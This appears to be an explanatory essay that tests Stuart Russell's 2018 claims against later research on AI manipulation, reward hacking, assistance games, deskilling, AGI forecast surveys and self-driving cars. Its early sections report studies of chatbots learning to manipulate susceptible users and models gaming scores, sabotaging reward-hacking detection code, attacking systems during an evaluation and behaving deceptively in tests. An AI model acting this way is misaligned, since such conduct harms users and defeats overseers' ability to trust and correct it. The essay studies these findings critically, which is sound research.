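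In the closest test of the incentive to manipulate users, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to win approval from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. Extra safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

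The experimenters set the system's objective here, so it is known. Optimising for approval is enough to produce manipulation if some people reward it. But simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, and the system found users who were already susceptible, whereas Russell said that feeds make people susceptible.

### Machines that pursue the score

Russell told Fridman that people had already put wrong objectives into machines "lots of times". In 2018 the examples came mostly from games and simulations, but now they come from models that companies sell.

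Reward hacking, or reward gaming, means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead found and submitted the answer that the scoring system had already computed. METR caught o3 gaming the score in about 30 per cent of 128 attempts on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 per cent of more than 1,000 attempts on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

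The rates therefore depend as much on the tests as on the model, and they count only the tricks that evaluators noticed. METR then did something more informative and asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user had intended. o3 answered no every time. So o3 apparently understood what people meant, as Pinker expected of an intelligent system, but it still gamed the score.

Training on a score can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that they knew it could cheat on. Once it had learned to cheat, it also did things nobody had trained it to do. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward gaming, it tried to sabotage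 the work about 12 per cent of the time.

The researchers removed most of this wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it generalised from cheating to sabotage far less. The score was the same in both cases, so the score alone does not determine what a model learns. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but the 12 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary products, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks.

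Gaming has since appeared outside experiments designed to provoke it. After OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. That autumn, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after it behaved deceptively in tests. This is weaker evidence of gaming, because a model can deceive people for reasons unrelated to a score.

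### An assistant that has to work out the goal

Russell's remedy, a machine that is uncertain about its objective, was still mostly theoretical in 2018. Researchers had solved assistance games, the formal version of this idea, only in tiny cases with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues tackled a game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

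The task is to build a house in Minecraft, a computer game in which players place and break blocks. The person can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain a point for each correct move and lose a point for each wrong one.

A standard method of trial-and-error training failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early on were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The researchers tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. As in the story of King Midas, the stated objective would fail to capture what the person wanted.

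AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses both players' actions so far to estimate, for each position, the probability of each type of block in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next move. A planner adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then simulates sequences of moves. It uses the network's predictions for the person's replies and averages the points over the houses the person might want.

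Suppose the assistant is 70 per cent sure that an empty position should hold stone. Placing stone there gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If it is only 40 per cent sure, the average is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to leave the position alone and watch what the person does.

The assistant also needs a model of how people behave. Assistants performed worst when they trained with simulated builders who pursued the goal almost perfectly, as the theory usually assumes people do. These builders finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results from a model that combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 building sessions.

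They then compared the assistant with two that they had trained by more conventional means. One predicted the person's next moves and made them, much as a code-completion tool does. The other had further training to imitate an expert human helper, which corresponds to an early stage in the training of chatbots. With a simulated person, the averages were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building moves | Share built by assistant |
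|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. Players particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high, a player could break one or two of the extra blocks and it would remove the rest.

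That is a small example of Russell's "don't do that", and nobody had programmed it in. But the experiment tested whether uncertainty makes an assistant useful and did not address the harder questions about control. The assistant had no off switch to protect or disable. Its practice and test houses came from the same collection, so the player always wanted roughly what the assistant expected. The experiment therefore did not cover the harder case, in which the player's goal is missing from the assistant's starting beliefs.

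The comparison also favored AssistanceZero more than it appears to. The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with a human helper, and Laidlaw and colleagues left out the next stage of chatbot training, which uses people's choices between answers. They argued that raters could hardly judge whether one step to the left was better than one step up.

Language models are a long way from this, because companies still train them to score well with human or automatic graders. Laidlaw and colleagues outline a different procedure but don't test it. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and the assistant would have to find out what the task was over a whole conversation. Another model that knew the task would then judge the result. This would reward the assistant for asking questions and remove the incentive to fool the user. The assistant might still gain by fooling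 the judge, since models that look for the scoring function in a programming task would presumably look for weaknesses in a judge too.

In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still treated training on human approval as the conventional method. By that year, Russell's central proposal had worked in a block-building game, but no one had used it to train a leading chatbot.

### Relying on machines and losing skill

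Russell worried about what overuse of AI would do to a civilisation over generations. Studies so far have covered months or minutes and measured individual skills.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*), the best-known study, covered four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

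A fall of six percentage points, or about a fifth, in three months would be startling if AI caused it, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that. The patients or the working conditions may have differed. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. A convincing test would need similar centres that had not adopted AI, observed over the same months. The result justifies running that test but doesn't reliably show how much skill doctors lose.

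Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause, though they deal with learning a skill rather than keeping one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The assistant did not make the developers significantly faster. The result fits Russell's worry about the incentive to learn, but the experiment was a single short session with the quiz straight afterwards.

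How much a chatbot harms learning depends a good deal on its design. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than those without one, but did 17 per cent worse in the exam, when they had to work alone. Another group used a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. They did even better in practice, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

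That second chatbot is a modest version of Russell's machine that declines to carry people up Everest. The experiment could not test whether people would override such a machine, as he feared, because the students had to use the version the researchers gave them.

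## Expert surveys and forecasts from 2018 to 2026

Russell gave Fridman no date for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. He thought the median estimate among AI researchers was 40 to 50 years, and shorter in Asia. He called himself "a little bit more conservative" and said it would probably take longer. He estimated very roughly that superhuman AI needed about half a dozen breakthroughs, any of which could come overnight.

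### Where the 40 to 50 years came from

The likely source is a 2016 survey reported by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Each researcher gave three points, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent after 9 years and 50 per cent after 45, so the 45-year figure is not quite the same as the median researcher's estimate.

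The figure was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Many of the Asian group had since moved away, so the gap is not a comparison of Asian and American laboratories.

Russell also said that very few people think superhuman AI won't happen within 75 years, and he named the roboticist Rodney Brooks and perhaps the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The North American figure fits badly with that claim, because those respondents, taken together, gave superhuman AI nearly an even chance of taking longer than 75 years.

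The survey also asked some respondents how long it would take before machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, and they answered 122 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so Russell could have taken a far longer forecast from the same survey.

### Why the later surveys don't form a series

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar result from a survey in late 2019. The big change came in the autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel in April and May 2026.

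| Survey | Milestone | 50 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task people can do now | 2060 |
| 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| 2026 | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2026 panel answered a different question, so comparing the surveys does not establish that experts became bolder in 2023 and then more cautious. To meet the panel's milestone, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The milestone is easier to reach because it excludes physical work and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a person, but the requirements that the system be on sale and that more than half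 the panel agree it qualifies make it harder.

The 2050 date is also conditional on the milestone arriving this century, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. For an overall chance of 50 per cent, the conditional chance must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 per cent. The panel gave conditional chances of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the comparable unconditional date is roughly 2057. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave a conditional date of 2047.

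The form of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the others named probabilities for fixed years. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged them.

The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 all asked the same question about tasks. The forecast date moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the following year, during which ChatGPT launched. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. The drop is good evidence that researchers changed their minds, but weaker evidence about when such machines will exist.

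Their shorter forecasts give some idea of how far to trust them. In 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years before it could prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. Three years later, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) included mathematics in a list, taken from a Stanford report, of fields that AI is already transforming. The 2026 panel was also slow. Its median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

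Opinion also shifted during 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the broadcaster Rob Wiblin says his attempt to explain why people were forecasting later dates for AGI was perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that at least matches people across the board. By November, some experts were saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). These experts are not a representative sample, but the panel answered too early to reflect whatever had changed their minds.

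### Russell's own forecast, then and now

Russell still avoids naming a year for AGI. In an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said that systems which combine language models with a search through possible reasoning steps are closer to AGI than language models alone, but probably not enough. He said new ideas are needed but declined to say what they might be. His gut feeling was that there is a 75 per cent chance that the investment bubble bursts before the breakthroughs come. A few weeks later, on the AI Futures podcast, he said that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away.

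By Russell's estimate, about half a dozen breakthroughs were still needed in 2018 and several in 2026. This is hard to check because people disagree about what counts as a breakthrough. One of the missing breakthroughs he named in *Human Compatible* was language and common sense. Language models now have a good deal of both, largely because of more data and computing power. Russell's 25 per cent estimate is no easier to check, since it depends on when investors lose patience. His 2018 guess that superhuman AI would take more than 40 or 50 years now looks less likely to be right, though nothing has yet refuted it.

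### Self-driving cars and the fear of another bust

Russell also worried about disappointment with AI. In the mid-1980s, companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. The systems ran on workstations costing $50,000 to $100,000 each. He said their methods for handling uncertain evidence were invalid and failed on larger problems. Many buyers never saw a profit, and an "AI winter" followed. He thought the technology of 2018 was sound but limited in scope, and that the most likely visible failure was the self-driving car. A prototype had changed lanes and overtaken on a freeway in 1987, and thirty years later prototypes were doing much the same.

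He supported this with a sum. A taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years drives for

8 × 3,600 × 365 × 10 ≈ 105 million seconds,

and could make a fatal mistake in any of them. To avoid one, the driver must get about 99.999999 per cent of seconds right, which is eight nines. A vision system that detects 98.3 per cent of vehicles has fewer than two. Russell said this left seven orders of magnitude to go. On his figures, the error rate has to fall from 1.7 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, a factor of 1.7 million, or slightly more than six orders of magnitude.

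The calculation compares a rate per second with a rate per vehicle, and most vehicles that a camera misses are not about to hit anyone. The camera also captures many frames. If it missed 1.7 per cent of vehicles in each frame independently, it would miss the same vehicle in five consecutive frames about once in 700 million times. Real failures are not independent, because glare that hides a truck in one frame usually hides it in the next. Still, the detection rate for a single frame makes the car seem much further from being safe than it was.

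The target of eight nines was too easy, because human drivers are closer to ten. The United States has about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Russell's taxi driver covers about 880,000 miles in ten years. At that rate, there would be one death in roughly 90 such careers.

Russell expected the hard part of self-driving to be unusual situations. He said Google's engineers kept adding rules for what a car should do, but every day they met a case the rules didn't cover, such as a little girl cycling the wrong way round a traffic circle. He thought a car would have to look ahead and reason about what other people might do.

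By January 2026 Russell was telling Handelsblatt that whole streets in San Francisco were full of cars without drivers. Waymo, which runs most of them, had published results for 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. It reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself, its cars keep to areas it has prepared, and remote staff can advise them. The distance is also too short to conclude much about deaths, since at the national rate human drivers would have been involved in only one or two. But the gap that Russell thought people were underestimating has largely closed in the cities where Waymo operates.

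In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. This visible failure did not cause an AI winter, because by then investors were excited about chatbots.

It is still unclear whether the financial half of Russell's warning will come true. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the report's conclusion that AI "is not yet paying its way". Investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, but the report finds no effect in macroeconomic data or company returns. Expert systems failed because they didn't work well enough, but AI companies could now fail even with products that work, if they have spent more on them than customers will pay.

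### Rutherford's moonshine

Fridman asked why most AI researchers were not concerned about the dangers. Russell blamed motivated cognition, believing what you would like to be true. He said researchers find it unsettling to think that their work might end the human race, so they find a reason why it couldn't. One scientist had told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Russell said his five-year-old could have seen what was wrong with that. He also listed the argument about a black hole beside the Earth as an example.

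Russell's historical example is nuclear physics. Physicists knew early in the twentieth century that atoms contained enormous energy. H. G. Wells wrote a novel about atomic bombs, and Frederick Soddy, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on isotopes, said in 1915 that a pound of atomic explosive would equal 150 tons of dynamite. But on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". In Russell's telling, Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard saw what it could mean with Hitler in power, and he kept his 1934 patent secret.

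Most of this is accurate. Wells's novel, *The World Set Free*, came out in 1914 rather than 1912, and Wells took the idea from an earlier book by Soddy, so their predictions weren't independent. Soddy's number was close for the Hiroshima bomb, the first used in war, which held about 141 pounds of uranium and exploded with the force of some 15,000 tons of TNT, or 106 tons per pound. The date of Szilard's idea comes from his own later recollections, which place it in the autumn of 1933 but don't firmly establish the day.

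Rutherford's motive is more doubtful. His technical reason was that firing particles at atoms used far more energy on average than it released. He was right about that method, but Szilard had a different idea, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off further reactions. The historian John Jenkin, in a 2011 article on what Rutherford really meant, points out that Rutherford had privately told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that the research might one day matter to the country's defence. If so, Rutherford was more dismissive in public than in private, which is perhaps more worrying than if he had been fooling himself.

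The case shows that the best expert in a field can be wrong about what is possible, and that the missing idea can arrive soon afterwards. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because people rarely retell stories in which the expert said no and was right. It is also a poor guide to how quickly a breakthrough leads to a machine. When Szilard had his idea, he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. German chemists split uranium only in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in 1945, almost twelve years after the speech.

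### Other reasons for not worrying

Researchers were more concerned about the risks than Fridman's question implied. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the same survey, 48 per cent wanted society to put more effort into reducing the risks, while 12 per cent wanted less. By 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome.

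Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests a simpler explanation for those who really were unworried: they didn't know the arguments. Russell's case partly depends on "instrumental convergence", the idea that resources and self-protection help with almost any goal, but only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of it. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This does not rule out motivated belief, since people may avoid reading what would upset them, and those who are already worried have more reason to read. Still, it is easier to check whether people know the arguments than to check their motives, and unfamiliarity is much easier to correct.

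Neither explanation fits Brooks well, because he knew the arguments and answered them in public. In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, he argued that people see a machine perform one task and assume it has the broad competence a person would need to do that task. He said they also extend exponential curves that are bound to flatten, and forget how slowly new technology spreads. In 2018 he told the writer Martin Ford that he expected AGI in 2200. He publishes dated predictions and scores them every January, which is more than most forecasters on either side do.

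His point about competence is somewhat weaker now that single models can do many different jobs. His point about slow spread is stronger, since thirty-odd years passed between the freeway prototype and the robotaxi. But that point is about how soon AI changes the world, and a laboratory could lose control of a system it had never sold.

Some people also have a motive to believe that AGI is near, including companies raising money and researchers who study its dangers. Russell's explanation can't settle who is right about the timing, because every side could use it against the others.

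### Stanford's hundred-year study

Russell gave Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years, as a "perfect example of people in denial". He said its latest report had called superhuman AI "probably not even possible". AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) makes a narrower claim. After complaining about frightening films and novels, the panel writes that in reality there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

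Russell's paraphrase was partly unfair, because a race of robots is not the same thing as a program that outthinks people, and the panel was mainly concerned with how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. But he was right that the claim needed an argument, and the overview gives none. Brooks, one of the two doubters Russell named, was on the panel and helped write the report Russell was criticizing.

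The panel was much more optimistic than Russell about self-driving cars, and wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace". Ten years later it is common only in parts of a few cities, so Russell's caution was more accurate.

The next panel annotated the 2016 text. The summary in *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2021) says that many harms were no longer hypothetical, includes bias and privacy among the concerns, and doesn't mention superhuman robots.

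The third report, published in November 2026, is much closer to Russell's view. One of its twelve main findings, as listed by Smith, is that AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, was a member of the panel. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, said that powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021. That is well short of saying that machines match people at everything, and none of the twelve findings gives a date for when they might.

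The report acknowledges that few people predicted where AI would be by 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) describes a talk in which Wooldridge asked why insiders in the field had underestimated how far they could get by making the same kind of model bigger. Fear of the consequences can hardly be the whole explanation, because they also failed to foresee the benefits.
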